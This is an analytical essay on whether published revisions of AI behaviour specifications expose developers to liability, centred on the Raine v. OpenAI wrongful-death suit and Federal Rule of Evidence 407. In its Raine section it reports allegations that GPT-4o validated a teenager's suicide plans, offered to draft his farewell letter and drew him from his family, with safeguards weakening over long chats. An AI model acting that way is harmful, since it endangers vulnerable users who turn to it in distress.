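# Whether publishing changes to AI behavior specifications creates legal disincentives for safety improvements

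## Behavior specifications and why a court would read them

A behavior specification, or spec, is a developer's written statement of how its AI model should behave. It covers questions such as which requests the model should refuse, whose instructions it should follow when two people want different things, and how it should answer someone in distress. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, publishes a spec called the Model Spec. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its spec a constitution. Microsoft published its own rulebook in September 2026, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026).

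Developers publish revisions to these documents, which leaves a dated record of how each company wanted its models to behave before and after a change. Plaintiffs have begun to use that record in court. In Raine v. OpenAI, a wrongful-death suit, the family cites published revisions of the Model Spec as part of its case. The worry is that this legal risk could discourage safety improvements. If a stricter rule from October helps prove that July's model was defective, a cautious company might keep the rule private or decide not to write it.

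### What a spec contains and how developers use it

The Model Spec ranks its rules. Since September 2025 the ranks, from highest to lowest, have been root, system, developer, user and guideline, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. Neither a user nor an outside developer can override a root-level rule. An explicit instruction can override a user-level default, such as objectivity, and hints in the conversation are enough to override a guideline, such as one about tone. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that OpenAI illustrates rules with short sample exchanges, usually pairing an answer that complies with one that does not. The company wants rules precise enough that two readers would agree on whether a given answer complies. That precision is useful to engineers, and it would be just as useful to a lawyer checking a chat log against the rules.

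Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) relies more on explanation. It sets out values and the reasons for them, keeps a short list of absolute prohibitions, and otherwise asks the model to use judgment. It acknowledges that clear rules "make violations easier to identify" and that relying on judgment makes behavior somewhat less predictable. A plaintiff would probably find fewer sentences in it that a particular conversation plainly violates.

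The two companies also use their documents differently. OpenAI trains its models toward the Model Spec and tests them against it, but names employees, users, developers, researchers and policymakers as its main readers. Anthropic wrote the constitution primarily for Claude. Anthropic says Claude models use the text to produce training material for later models, including conversations in which the constitution might matter, answers that fit its values, and rankings of possible answers. Askell and colleagues state that the document's content "directly shapes Claude's behavior". Such a statement would help a plaintiff who has to connect a passage of text with something a model did. That connection is harder to show with the Model Spec, because OpenAI presents it as a description of the behavior it wants and leaves out how it produces that behavior.

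### Versions and dates

OpenAI released the first Model Spec in 2024. With the second release, in February 2025, it gave up its copyright in the text, moved the source to GitHub, and announced that it would no longer write a blog post for every update. The GitHub repository keeps every released version from February 12, 2025 onward. Individual versions also have dated web addresses; OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* links to the one for October 29, 2026. The release notes often give the reason for a change as well as its content. Anyone can compare two versions, and the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) did so in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* within five days of the October 2026 release.

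The constitution is dated January 21, 2026. Anthropic promised to keep an up-to-date version on its website but did not mention an archive of old ones. The omission may matter little in litigation, because Anthropic also waived its copyright, so anyone may keep and republish old versions.

### The gap between the text and the model

Both companies warn that their models fall short of their published specifications. OpenAI says the Model Spec is "not a claim that our models already behave this way ...". It usually writes the Spec to describe the behavior it intends for some point between the present and three months ahead. OpenAI gives several reasons for the gap. Training may lag behind an update, or may accidentally teach a model something contrary to the Spec. No training process covers every situation that users create. A model can also learn to give the right answers in training for reasons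 that make it behave wrongly in other situations.

OpenAI has measured how often its models comply with the Spec. On a set of test scenarios covering the whole document, GPT-4o complied 72% of the time, o3 80%, GPT-5 Instant 82% and GPT-5 Thinking 89%. Two later models, GPT-5.3 Instant (84%) and GPT-5.4 Thinking (87%), scored slightly lower than GPT-5 Thinking. These figures predate GPT-6, but the company repeated in October 2026 that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, as Constantin noted. OpenAI cautioned that a small part of the apparent improvement comes from measuring older models against more recent policies. This matters in litigation because a plaintiff who holds last year's model to this year's spec makes the same comparison.

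Anthropic gives a similar warning. Askell and colleagues write that Claude's behavior "might not always reflect the constitution's ideals." They promise to report departures from those ideals, for example in system cards, which describe a model's tests and known faults.

Outsiders have trouble measuring how closely a model follows its spec. Alan Chan argues in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* that the public evidence is patchy because some rules have no clearly matching test, and tests can miss the very long conversations in which safeguards weaken. He also raises the possibility that a developer could respond to criticism by changing its spec but not its model. Such a revision would not have prevented any injury.

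A spec is good evidence of what a company wanted, but a court needs the conversations themselves to establish what its model did. The companies' disclaimers help a developer answer the charge that it promised perfect compliance, but they also show that the developer knew its model sometimes broke the rules, and a plaintiff might then ask what users were told about those failures.

### The law a plaintiff would use

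Suppose a company sells a portable electric heater that keeps running after it falls over. A dog knocks one over, the curtains catch fire, and the owner is burned. The next year, the company adds a switch that cuts the power when the heater tips over.

In a claim for *negligence*, the owner must show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the fire. The level of caution the law requires is called the standard of care. The parties argue about the company's conduct, including what it knew, what it tested, and how its actions compare with what a careful manufacturer would have done.

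Under *strict product liability*, the owner must prove that the heater was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but need not prove carelessness. This claim is available only for products, and an AI developer can dispute that a chatbot is one.

A *design defect* is a flaw in the plan of the whole product line, rather than a fault in one badly assembled unit. Under the consumer-expectations test, a jury asks whether the heater was less safe than an ordinary buyer would expect. Under the risk-benefit test, it asks whether the dangers of the design outweighed its advantages. Many American courts applying this second test require the owner to point to a safer design the company could have used, and the obvious candidate here is a heater with the tip-over switch.

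*Failure to warn* is a separate claim. Even if the heater's design was acceptable, the company may be liable for not warning buyers about a danger it knew of or should have foreseen, such as a fire if a pet knocks the heater over near a curtain.

Once the suit is under way, *discovery* requires each side to hand over relevant documents, published or not. The owner's lawyers can ask for test reports, complaints from other customers, and the emails in which engineers argued about the switch. Confidential legal advice is the main thing they cannot get.

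*Punitive damages* are added to compensation to punish especially bad conduct. The owner has a case for them if the emails show that managers had read about a dozen earlier fires and left the switch out to save two dollars a unit, but not if nobody at the company had reason to suspect the danger.

### What a plaintiff can draw from the versions

According to OpenAI's release notes, the Model Spec revision of October 27, 2025 extended the section on self-harm to cover signs of delusions and mania, with examples of how a model should acknowledge a person's feelings without reinforcing ungrounded beliefs. It also added a root-level section against language that could foster isolation or emotional reliance on the model. A court might read these changes in a case about a user who came to harm in August, before the revision, after a chatbot had spent weeks agreeing with his delusions.

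The plaintiff's lawyers could use the revision to show knowledge of the risk, which matters most for negligence and punitive damages. But the new text alone proves only that OpenAI knew of the problem by late October. The earlier history is in the company's files. OpenAI says that any employee may comment or propose changes, that dozens have contributed text, and that patterns staff notice in development and testing are among the usual causes of an update. A comment from June proposing the October rule would help the plaintiff far more than the rule itself, and he would get it through discovery.

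The revision could also be evidence that *a safer alternative was available*, the counterpart of the tip-over switch. This inference is weaker because writing that a model should not reinforce delusions is much easier than training one to comply after a hundred messages, and a sentence in a spec does not prove that anyone could do that in August. However, OpenAI says that it limits the Spec to behavior that its models already show or for which it has "concrete near-term plans to implement". A plaintiff would quote that line to argue that the safer design was at most a few months away.

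A plaintiff can also use a spec as a standard the company set for itself, relying on the version in force on the day of the injury. If that version told the model to handle such a conversation differently, the plaintiff can argue that the product failed to meet the company's own standard. The company would reply that it had aimed higher than the law requires and should not be held liable for falling short. This argument does not depend on the spec having been revised. A revision that makes the model more cautious about some risk can therefore be used against the developer in two ways. Plaintiffs injured before the revision can cite it as evidence about the earlier model, and those injured afterward can cite it as the rule that the later model broke.

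### The disincentive claim in two parts

The claim that the law discourages safety improvements assumes that developers weigh the benefits of a revision (fewer injuries, fewer future lawsuits, a better product) against the extra money they expect to pay because the revision makes past or future cases easier to prove. The claim is true to the extent that this extra cost leads developers to revise less, or later, than they would if courts never saw the change.

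Developers do consider legal exposure. In the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) listed protecting the company "from legal and reputational harm" among its goals, and its legal department is among those who weigh in on changes. This makes it plausible that publishing changes creates a legal disincentive for safety improvements, but it does not show that any company has dropped a safety rule because it feared what a jury would decide.

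The claim also conflates making a safety revision with publishing it. Liability might deter a developer from making the revision, which would leave the model as dangerous as it was, or only from publishing it, in which case the model would improve without the public learning what changed. OpenAI's release notes show that a developer can change a model's behavior before publishing new wording on the same subject. On October 3, 2025, OpenAI announced an update that trained GPT-5 Instant to detect signs of distress more accurately, more than three weeks before the new mental-health text appeared in the Model Spec.

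A plaintiff who has already sued can still obtain a private revision through discovery, so secrecy gives a developer limited protection from the legal risk of having made it. Publishing the change adds to that risk because a lawyer can find it for free before filing a complaint, and it may prompt suits that nobody would otherwise have brought. If this added exposure is what worries developers, they will probably continue the safety work but stop publishing it. That would still be a loss because, as Chan points out, published specs help parents decide whether a model suits their children and let users report behavior that departs from the stated aim.

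A developer could also publish a vaguer specification rather than none. Chan warns that pressure to demonstrate compliance could lead developers to make their specs vague or omit behaviors they expect to find difficult. He was writing about transparency and left its interaction with liability as an open question, but fear of a jury would give developers the same incentive.

### Tightening and loosening

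Some revisions tighten a specification, and others loosen it by letting the model do more, or refuse less, where there is some risk. The principles for users under 18 that OpenAI added in December 2025 clearly tightened its specification. The release of October 29, 2026 is harder to classify, and lawyers for either side could quote from it. Mowshowitz found that it moved the rule on controlling side effects, meaning the unintended consequences of a model's actions, from root level to user level, where a user can explicitly override it. He regretted the change, though he reported an assessment from Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, that it made no practical difference. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reported that the same release expanded the guidance on side effects. The release also contains a new section telling the model to support human oversight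 and shutdown.

The legal difference is mostly timing. When the heater company adds its switch after the fire, the switch is a subsequent remedial measure, meaning a step taken after a harm that would have made the harm less likely had it been taken earlier. US Federal Rule of Evidence 407 keeps evidence of many such measures from the jury. Suppose instead that the company fitted the switch in 2024, removed it in 2026 because it kept tripping on thick carpet, and the fire came in 2027. The owner would point to the 2024 design as proof that the company knew the danger and had a remedy. Rule 407 would not help the company, because it adopted that remedy before the fire.

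Developers can have good reasons to loosen a rule, so legal pressure against loosening does not always serve safety. Askell and colleagues give the example of a rule that Claude should always recommend professional help when emotional topics come up, even in unusual cases where this does not serve the person. They worry that training on such a rule could teach the model to care more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to. A developer that tries a strict rule may later find that it does this kind of harm and want to withdraw it. If every later plaintiff can use the withdrawal as evidence, the developer has a reason not to try the strict rule in the first place. Legal protection that covers only revisions that tighten rules would not remove that reason.

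## Raine v. OpenAI: published revisions in a wrongful-death suit

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025. He had started using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, mostly for schoolwork, and over the following months he told it about his anxiety and then about wanting to die. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco. They allege that GPT-4o, the model Adam used, drew him away from his family, gave him information about suicide methods and validated his plans.

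The original complaint focused on testing, which the family said OpenAI had cut short to get GPT-4o to market. Eight weeks later, the family's law firm, Edelson PC, filed its *First Amended Complaint*, which included a history of the rules OpenAI had written for ChatGPT. The firm did not need discovery to write that history. The news alert announcing the filing, *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), links to three sets of rules on OpenAI's websites.

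| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2022 | OpenAI's behavior guidelines call for refusals of certain self-harm content |
| May 8, 2024 | The first Model Spec tells the assistant to stay in conversations about mental health |
| May 13, 2024 | OpenAI launches GPT-4o |
| February 12, 2025 | The second Model Spec lists "disallowed content" without mentioning self-harm |
| April 11, 2025 | Adam Raine dies |
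| August 26, 2025 | His parents sue, and OpenAI publishes a post on how its safeguards can weaken |
| October 22, 2025 | The family files the amended complaint |

The family says these documents show that OpenAI had a clear safety rule and removed it in two steps, both times to keep users talking. The documents support parts of that account.

### The 2022 guidelines

The earliest document is a "Snapshot of ChatGPT Model Behavior Guidelines". It lists kinds of inappropriate content, and the assistant should refuse requests for them with a reply such as "I can't answer that." One kind is self-harm, which OpenAI defined as content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" acts such as suicide, cutting and eating disorders. Edelson PC reads this as a ban on any discussion of suicide, under which ChatGPT would have flatly refused to respond to a user who confided suicidal thoughts.

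The wording covers only requests for content, and a teenager who writes that life feels meaningless has not asked for anything that promotes self-harm. The word "depicts" is broad and gives the family some basis for their argument, but the passage they reproduce does not mention users in distress. The guidelines also say that "you" should "still take on a task" while "the Assistant" should refuse, so OpenAI seems to have been addressing the people who prepared training examples.

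None of this establishes how ChatGPT responded in 2023 when someone mentioned suicide. It may well have refused, but the family will need old conversations to prove it, because the rest of their argument depends on the flat refusal having been a working safeguard that OpenAI removed.

### The first Model Spec

Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2024), the assistant was supposed to give users discussing mental health a space "to feel heard and understood", encourage them to seek support, offer crisis resources where applicable, and not "change or quit the conversation". The family's lawyers describe staying in the conversation as the primary directive and the ban on encouraging self-harm as secondary.

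In OpenAI's first Model Spec, "The assistant must not encourage or enable self-harm" was a rule, which neither users nor outside developers could override. Staying in the conversation was a default, which they could override, so it ranked below the rule. Edelson PC's quotation of the default stops one sentence before OpenAI's reminder that the rule also applies. In the sample exchange under the rule, a user asks about suicide methods, and the approved reply still declines to help before turning to the user's difficulties.

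In the May 2024 text, OpenAI told its model to keep talking to a suicidal user and gave no point at which it should stop, though the text does not show that OpenAI abolished refusals. It is fair to criticize this default because it discouraged the model from ending the conversation, which would have limited the damage if the ban on encouragement failed in practice.

The date also complicates the family's allegation that the new document "reprogrammed" ChatGPT. OpenAI wrote in it that the company had "not yet used the Model Spec in its current form", although parts came from documents it had already used in training. GPT-4o launched five days later, so it probably did not learn its behavior from this text. The instruction to stay may have come from one of the older documents, in which case OpenAI changed its approach earlier than the family thinks. Or the instruction may have reached GPT-4o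 only through later updates. OpenAI's training records would show which happened.

### The February 2025 revision

Second, the family alleges that OpenAI moved self-harm from its "disallowed content" to a section called "Take extra care in risky situations", where they argue the model only had to "try to prevent imminent real-world harm". The *Raine v. OpenAI* news alert makes the stronger claim that OpenAI downgraded the prohibition on encouraging self-harm to an instruction to take care.

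That stronger claim is wrong. OpenAI (2025) gave self-harm its own heading, "Do not encourage self-harm", and made it a platform-level rule, the highest rank at the time. The assistant still "must not encourage or enable self-harm". OpenAI added that the assistant should always advise users in imminent danger to get immediate help, and the sample exchange still contained a refusal. The phrase about trying to prevent imminent harm comes from a neighboring rule, illustrated with a gas leak, a chainsaw and a smoking pan. Edelson PC concedes in the complaint that the ban remained, but argues that OpenAI knew it did not work.

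The point about disallowed content is partly right, since the February list omits self-harm. But OpenAI could not have removed self-harm from that category, because the May 2024 rules had no category called disallowed content. They placed the self-harm ban under information hazards, meaning dangerous knowledge such as how to build a weapon. In February OpenAI made information hazards a type of disallowed content and moved the self-harm ban elsewhere. The rule on information hazards still barred detailed steps for activities that "could harm people or property", which arguably covers suicide methods.

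Other edits softened the text, though the lawyers make less of them. The May version said the assistant should encourage users to seek support, while the February revision said it should "gently encourage users to consider" doing so, and only "when appropriate". The instruction that the assistant "should not" change or quit the conversation became "should never". But OpenAI also added warnings against unrealistic reassurance and against "normalizing harmful behavior". It is hard to say what net effect the revision would have had on a model.

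In a note of the same date added to *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024), OpenAI emphasized customizability and intellectual freedom and said guardrails would remain to reduce the risk of real harm. OpenAI dated the next version of the spec April 11, 2025, the day Adam died, so the February text was current during his last two months.

### Whether the revisions changed what Adam read

Edelson PC argues that GPT-4o followed the February text. The lawyers reduce its mental-health guidance to three steps (acknowledge the emotion, reassure, continue the conversation) and match them to lines from the chat logs. In one exchange, Adam worried that his parents would blame themselves. ChatGPT responded with sympathy, told him he did not owe anyone his survival, and offered to help write a farewell letter.

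Although the reply's tone fits the guidance, its content violates it, because helping a teenager prepare for suicide enables self-harm, which the February text prohibited at the highest rank. OpenAI could therefore accept that all the quoted messages are genuine and still deny that the revision caused any of them.

The timing of Adam's use does not settle the matter either. According to the family, his use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January 2025 to more than 300 a day in April. The *Raine v. OpenAI* news alert reports that the share containing self-harm language rose from 1.6% to 17%. The family attributes the increase to the February revision, but they also allege that ChatGPT was discussing suicide methods with Adam by January, before OpenAI released the revision. Deepening depression or a growing attachment to the chatbot could produce the same increase in messages. Comparing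 how GPT-4o handled many such conversations before and after February 12 would provide better evidence.

OpenAI filed its answer in November 2025. It denied that ChatGPT caused Adam's death and argued that he had misused the product in breach of its terms, which require users under 18 to have a parent's permission. It also stated that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to seek help. If that count is right, the model followed the instruction to offer crisis resources while breaking the rule against enabling self-harm, perhaps sometimes in the same conversation.

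This suggests that the family could instead present the February text as a standard that OpenAI set and then failed to meet. That theory is hard to reconcile with the claim that the model was obeying instructions, and the complaint already has some similar tensions. In one passage the lawyers write that the Model Spec "commanded ChatGPT to refuse self-harm requests". In another they date the end of the refusal rule to May 2024, and in a third to February 2025. Plaintiffs may plead alternatives, but a jury will probably want one account of when the safeguard disappeared.

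The plaintiffs also argue that the instructions contradicted one another, because OpenAI told the model to "assume best intentions" and not to ask users to clarify their intent. In the February text, OpenAI made the assumption of good intentions subject to the limits on harmful content. The instruction not to ask about intent appears in a rule on illicit behavior, where OpenAI also told the assistant to refuse anyone who reveals an illicit purpose. A model might still have handled the combination badly, but the text alone is not proof that it did.

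### Reasons for not ending the conversation

The family argues that OpenAI included the instruction to stay for commercial reasons, because longer conversations mean more engagement. OpenAI's stated reason in the February text was that it wanted the assistant to avoid judgment, stigmatization and dismissiveness, help the user feel heard, and provide referrals that might lead to further help. Both versions include an example of a bad reply, in which the assistant tells a suicidal user that it is not comfortable with the topic and suggests another one. "Change or quit the conversation" seems to have referred to this kind of dismissal.

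The reason is plausible. Someone who has just disclosed a suicidal thought and reads "I can't answer that" may not disclose it again to anyone. But OpenAI cited no clinical research for the instruction in its mental-health guidance, and some clinicians disagreed with its approach. According to Edelson PC, a group of them published an open letter on September 17, 2025. They recommended that whenever a user expresses suicidal thoughts, ChatGPT immediately say that it is not human and cannot provide the support the person needs, then direct them to someone they trust or to 988, the American crisis line.

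OpenAI had classed a rather similar reply as a violation. In that reply, the assistant says it is not a therapist, encourages the user to find one and gives the crisis line. The clinicians' letter therefore counts against OpenAI's guidance, but it does not vindicate the 2022 guidelines, because their sample refusal does not refer the user to anyone. The clinicians wanted the user handed over to other people, which neither a bare refusal nor an open-ended conversation does.

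The family names the old refusal as the safer design. OpenAI can reply that it was not, and a jury weighing risks against benefits would need evidence of how each kind of response affects people in crisis. There are also designs between the two. In an undated post on sensitive conversations, OpenAI describes working with mental health experts to train ChatGPT to detect warning signs that build up over a conversation, so it can refuse a dangerous request, de-escalate and guide the user toward support.

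### What the revisions are supposed to prove

In the design-defect claims, the family's lawyers cite the revisions as proof that a safer design already existed. Edelson PC argues that alternatives were "feasible and obvious" because ChatGPT had refused to engage on suicide for years, and that a reasonable company would have kept the earlier rule. The lawyers add that OpenAI still used hard refusals for requests that infringed copyright. If the defendant has already sold the alternative, the plaintiff can skip much of the usual argument over whether engineers could have built it. As with the heater whose maker removed the tip-over switch, the change came before the injury, so a rule that excludes later safety measures would not apply. The argument is weakest on the 2022 text, because it fails if ChatGPT never had the blanket refusal that the family describes.

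In the failure-to-warn claims, the lawyers use the revisions as evidence of knowledge, alleging that OpenAI knew of the danger because it knew it had weakened its own rules. That inference is weak on its own, since a company may change a rule in the belief that the new one is safer. An explanatory passage in the February text, published two months before Adam died, is stronger evidence. In it, OpenAI acknowledged that the assistant "might cause harm by simply following user or developer instructions" and gave self-harm instructions as an example.

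The damaging sentence honestly explains why the rules exist, and OpenAI could have left it out without changing the model. The family's use of it gives developers a reason to publish only the rules and withhold their thinking about risks.

The family's best evidence of OpenAI's knowledge comes from the company's moderation system rather than a spec. They allege that the system flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, and that no intervention followed. Those flags concern Adam himself and would be just as damaging if OpenAI had published nothing about its models' behavior. Publication may even help the company a little. The family argues that OpenAI should have warned users that it had changed the rules on suicide, and OpenAI can respond that it posted the new rules on its website, though few parents would have read them.

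The revisions also bear on intent. According to the *Raine v. OpenAI* news alert, the new evidence "changes the legal theory from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct", which could raise the damages. The complaint is more restrained. In it, Edelson PC accuses OpenAI of "conscious disregard" for the safety of young users and invokes section 3294 of the California Civil Code, which governs punitive damages. Conscious disregard means roughly that the company knew of the danger and went ahead anyway, even if nobody wanted a user to come to harm.

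A dated revision is good evidence that someone at OpenAI chose the new wording deliberately, but it does not show why. The family infers a motive from the approaching GPT-4o launch, competition with Google and the growth in Adam's use, while OpenAI's published explanation concerns stigma. Emails and internal comments on the drafts would be far more informative than either. The public revisions were enough for the family to allege deliberate misconduct in the complaint, but whether the allegation succeeds will probably depend on private records.

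### Statements and changes after Adam's death

OpenAI published "Helping people when they need it most" on the day the Raines sued. The company said its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges, and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". As an example, it said ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but give an answer that violates the safeguards after many messages over a long period.

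Edelson PC treats the post as an admission, arguing that OpenAI knew of the fault, that it affected ordinary use, and that the company had hidden it while working on a fix and chose to keep selling the product. The post solidly supports the claim that OpenAI knew by late August. But OpenAI wrote that it had learned of the problem "over time" and gave no dates, so the post alone does not establish what it knew in April. The lawyers are also inconsistent about how much weight to give the post. Later in the complaint, they call the weakening of safeguards a distraction from the removal of the refusal rule, and they contend that ChatGPT often gave Adam no warning even in a first exchange.

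The plaintiffs' lawyers make similar use of a test result. In the system card for GPT-5, published on August 7, 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-4o scored 73.5% on the self-harm instructions category in conversations with several turns. It had scored 100% when testers sent it a single harmful question. The lawyers infer that OpenAI had tested GPT-4o almost entirely with single questions before launch. This may be the case's clearest example of the disincentive at issue. OpenAI adopted a more realistic safety test and published an unflattering result for an older model, and within weeks the plaintiffs were citing the new test as proof that the earlier testing was inadequate.

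After the suit, OpenAI introduced parental controls and a Council on Well-Being and AI. In the complaint, Edelson PC dismisses them as "cosmetic changes that are meant only to manage public perception". Parents have to find the controls and switch them on, OpenAI does not verify ages, and a Washington Post reporter got around the controls within minutes. The lawyers write that none of the council's eight members is an expert in suicide prevention. Their main objection is that OpenAI had not brought back the refusal rule. They also quote Altman's October 14, 2025, announcement that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" because of mental health concerns and could now "safely relax the restrictions in most cases".

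The plaintiffs' lawyers call the new controls worthless, which gives up most of the argument that OpenAI could have prevented the death by adopting them sooner. In return, they gain evidence of motive and a stronger case for the court order they want. It would require age verification, parental consent, an automatic end to conversations about suicide methods, refusals that users cannot get around, and quarterly audits by an independent monitor. A judge would have less reason to order these measures if OpenAI had already implemented them well.

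A developer deciding whether to add a safeguard after a death has little to fear from this argument, because doing nothing would invite a worse one. It has more reason to worry about announcing a half-finished measure. Whether a jury could hear about the new controls as proof of an earlier defect is a separate question, whose answer may differ between the negligence and strict liability claims. The suit did not stop OpenAI from publishing changes. It released its next revision of the Model Spec five days after the amended complaint, though it had presumably been preparing the text for some time.

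### Where the coordinated cases stand

Other families and users sued OpenAI over similar harms, and in November 2025 some of them asked California's courts to put the cases before one judge. Judge Stephen Murphy granted the request in the Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), dated February 3. The order covered twelve suits, including Raine, under the name ChatGPT Product Liability Cases (JCCP 5431), and recommended San Francisco as the site. OpenAI supported coordination and Matthew Raine opposed it. Murphy paused all twelve cases until a coordination trial judge took over, and until then neither side could file discovery motions or continue disputes over the complaints.

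The group has since grown to 33 suits before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (The San Francisco Focal, December 1, 2026). The Habib family lost their 15-year-old son, Mathias, in April 2026, a year after Adam's death. They allege that ChatGPT neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services when he expressed suicidal thoughts. By then OpenAI had added its text on emotional reliance and its principles for users under 18. The Habibs could therefore cite these stricter revisions as OpenAI's own standard, while the Raines could cite them only as later changes.

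The parties are still arguing about whether ChatGPT is a product. OpenAI maintains that it is a service, and a ruling that it is would defeat the strict liability claims. The court's decision on this question will also matter to whether the revisions are admitted as evidence, because California courts are more willing to admit later safety changes in strict liability cases.

Courts have decided little else so far. *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, a January 2026 article by lawyers on Mondaq, noted that the Raine court had not resolved duty, defect or causation. It added that a comparable case against Character Technologies, which makes a companion chatbot, survived an early challenge in a Florida federal court in May 2025 and then settled. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reported that in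 April 2026 a federal judge in California ruled on the overlap between two suits over the same deaths, letting the federal suit continue alongside the state case.

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled, in Raine or any other case, on whether plaintiffs may use revisions of a behavior specification as evidence. The coordinated cases do not appear to have a trial date, and judges often wait until shortly before trial to decide what evidence a jury may see.

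## US Federal Rule 407: later safety changes kept from the jury

In a federal trial, an argument over whether jurors may hear about a stricter spec would start with Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. It is an exclusionary rule, which keeps relevant evidence from the jury for a reason of policy or fairness. Most states have an identical or very similar rule, according to *Who Knew?* (Boyko and Vacca, 2007). The coordinated ChatGPT cases are in a California court, which applies the state's own version of the rule and treats strict liability differently.

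Rule 407 limits only what a plaintiff may prove at trial. The plaintiff can still quote a revision in a complaint and request the drafts and emails behind it in discovery.

### The text and its exceptions

Rule 407 applies to measures that "would have made an earlier injury or harm less likely to occur." A plaintiff may not use evidence of such a measure to prove negligence, culpable conduct, a defect in a product or its design, or the need for a warning or instruction. Those are the main things a plaintiff would want to prove with a later spec.

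A revision that tightens a spec probably counts as a measure under the rule. The drafting committee's original note, reproduced in Crushendo's *FRE 407*, gives examples that include repairs, new safety devices, the firing of employees and "changes in company rules". A spec is a set of company rules for a model. *"Remedial Measures" Defined*, a section of a book on evidence, gives an example from First Security Bank v. Union Pacific (8th Circuit, 1998). Several months after an accident at a railroad crossing, a Union Pacific memo instructed employees to enforce a policy against leaving cars within 250 feet of the crossing.

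The rule's application is less clear if a developer changes the text but the model stays the same. *A Proposal to Amend Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence* argues that a measure must actually prevent future harm or be "reasonably calculated" to do so. On that view, a developer seeking to exclude evidence of the change might have to show the judge that the new wording was used in training, or at least that it was part of a plan to change the model. The unsuccessful Model Code of Evidence of 1942 expressly covered the adoption of a plan to take a precaution, but the drafters of Rule 407 did not keep those words.

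The judge may admit evidence of a later safety measure for other purposes, such as impeachment, which means contradicting a witness. If a company's engineer testifies that nobody could have made the model safer, the plaintiff's lawyer may ask about the safeguard the company added three months later. Judges have to keep this exception narrow, because almost every defense witness will say the product was safe, and the rule would exclude very little if that were enough to trigger the exception.

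The other purposes the rule names are proving ownership, control and the feasibility of precautions, but only if the defendant disputes them. Control could matter when a company builds a chatbot on another company's model. If the model's maker argued that it had no control over how the chatbot treated users, the plaintiff could show that the maker later changed that treatment by revising its spec.

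The feasibility exception is probably the most important for AI developers. If the heater company claims that no tip-over switch would have worked, the owner may show the jury the switch the company fitted a year later. The company can avoid this by conceding that it could have fitted one. An AI developer would naturally argue that a rule is easier to write than to train into a model. That argument disputes feasibility, so it could allow the plaintiff to show the jury the later rule. Conceding feasibility would keep the rule out on this ground but would give the plaintiff part of the proof that a safer design was available.

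When jurors hear about a later measure, the judge can instruct them to consider it for one purpose only, which is called a limiting instruction. The judge can instead exclude the evidence under Rule 403 if the risk of unfair prejudice or confusion substantially outweighs its value.

### Why the rule exists

The drafting committee gave two justifications. The first is that a repair is weak evidence of fault, since a careful person may also add a safeguard after an accident. The committee quoted an English judge, Baron Bramwell, who in 1869 rejected the idea that the world must have been "foolish before" because it grows wiser with age. The US Supreme Court took a similar view in Columbia & Puget Sound Railroad v. Hawthorne (1892), where the owner of a sawmill altered the machinery after a pulley fell on a worker. But the committee accepted that a jury could still reasonably treat a repair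 as some evidence of fault, and said that weak relevance alone would not justify excluding it.

The second justification, which the committee called "more impressive", is that people should not have to fear that making something safer will make them lose a lawsuit. In Morse v. Minneapolis & St. Louis Railway (1883), the Minnesota Supreme Court warned that admitting evidence of repairs "virtually holds out an inducement for continued negligence." People now make a more specific version of this argument about behavior specifications.

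Nobody has shown that defendants avoid safety changes for fear that a jury will hear about them. Boyko and Vacca quote the Wisconsin Supreme Court, which found in D.L. v. Huebner (1983) that this argument had "little, if any, basis in reality". The court knew of no empirical evidence that people are aware of the rule or act on it, and thought most would rather fix a defect than face a lawsuit from each new victim. *A Proposal to Amend Rule 407* reports a similar objection from Rice, a law professor, that the argument assumes people know the rule and, without it, would rather risk future injuries than increase their chance of losing the current case.

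The first assumption is more realistic for an AI developer than for a homeowner with a broken step, because the developer's lawyers help review the spec. The second is no more realistic, because a developer with millions of users that doesn't fix a known fault can expect many more injuries, and plaintiffs will have its internal records of the fault.

According to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Minutes of the Meeting of November 5, 2021* (2021), the chair, Judge Patrick Schiltz, called the policy rationale for Rule 407 weak and said he would be open to abolishing the rule. All the members voted against abolition. Several argued that the rule was longstanding and important to the bar and that removing it would cause significant disruption. Those are reasons to keep the rule, but they don't show that it prevents injuries.

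### What changed in 1997

The original 1975 rule mentioned only negligence and culpable conduct. When strict product liability suits became common, federal appeals courts disagreed about whether the rule covered them. The Eighth and Tenth Circuits held that it did not, while most others, including the Seventh Circuit in Flaminio v. Honda (1984), held that it did. The 1997 amendment adopted the majority view by adding product defects and warnings to the rule's text. A plaintiff in federal court therefore cannot avoid the rule by dropping the negligence claim and alleging only that the model was defective.

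The amendment also settled a dispute about timing. The 1975 text covered measures taken after "an event", which some courts read to mean the sale of the product. In Petree v. Victor Fluid Power (3rd Circuit, 1989), the court excluded evidence of warning labels that a manufacturer began putting on its hydraulic presses after it sold the one that injured the plaintiff, but before the accident. The committee rejected that reading in its 1997 note to *Rule 407*. Citing Chase v. General Motors (4th Circuit, 1988), it said the rule does not cover measures taken before the injury, even if the company took them after designing or making the product. A 2011 revision shortened the wording, but the committee did not intend it to change any result.

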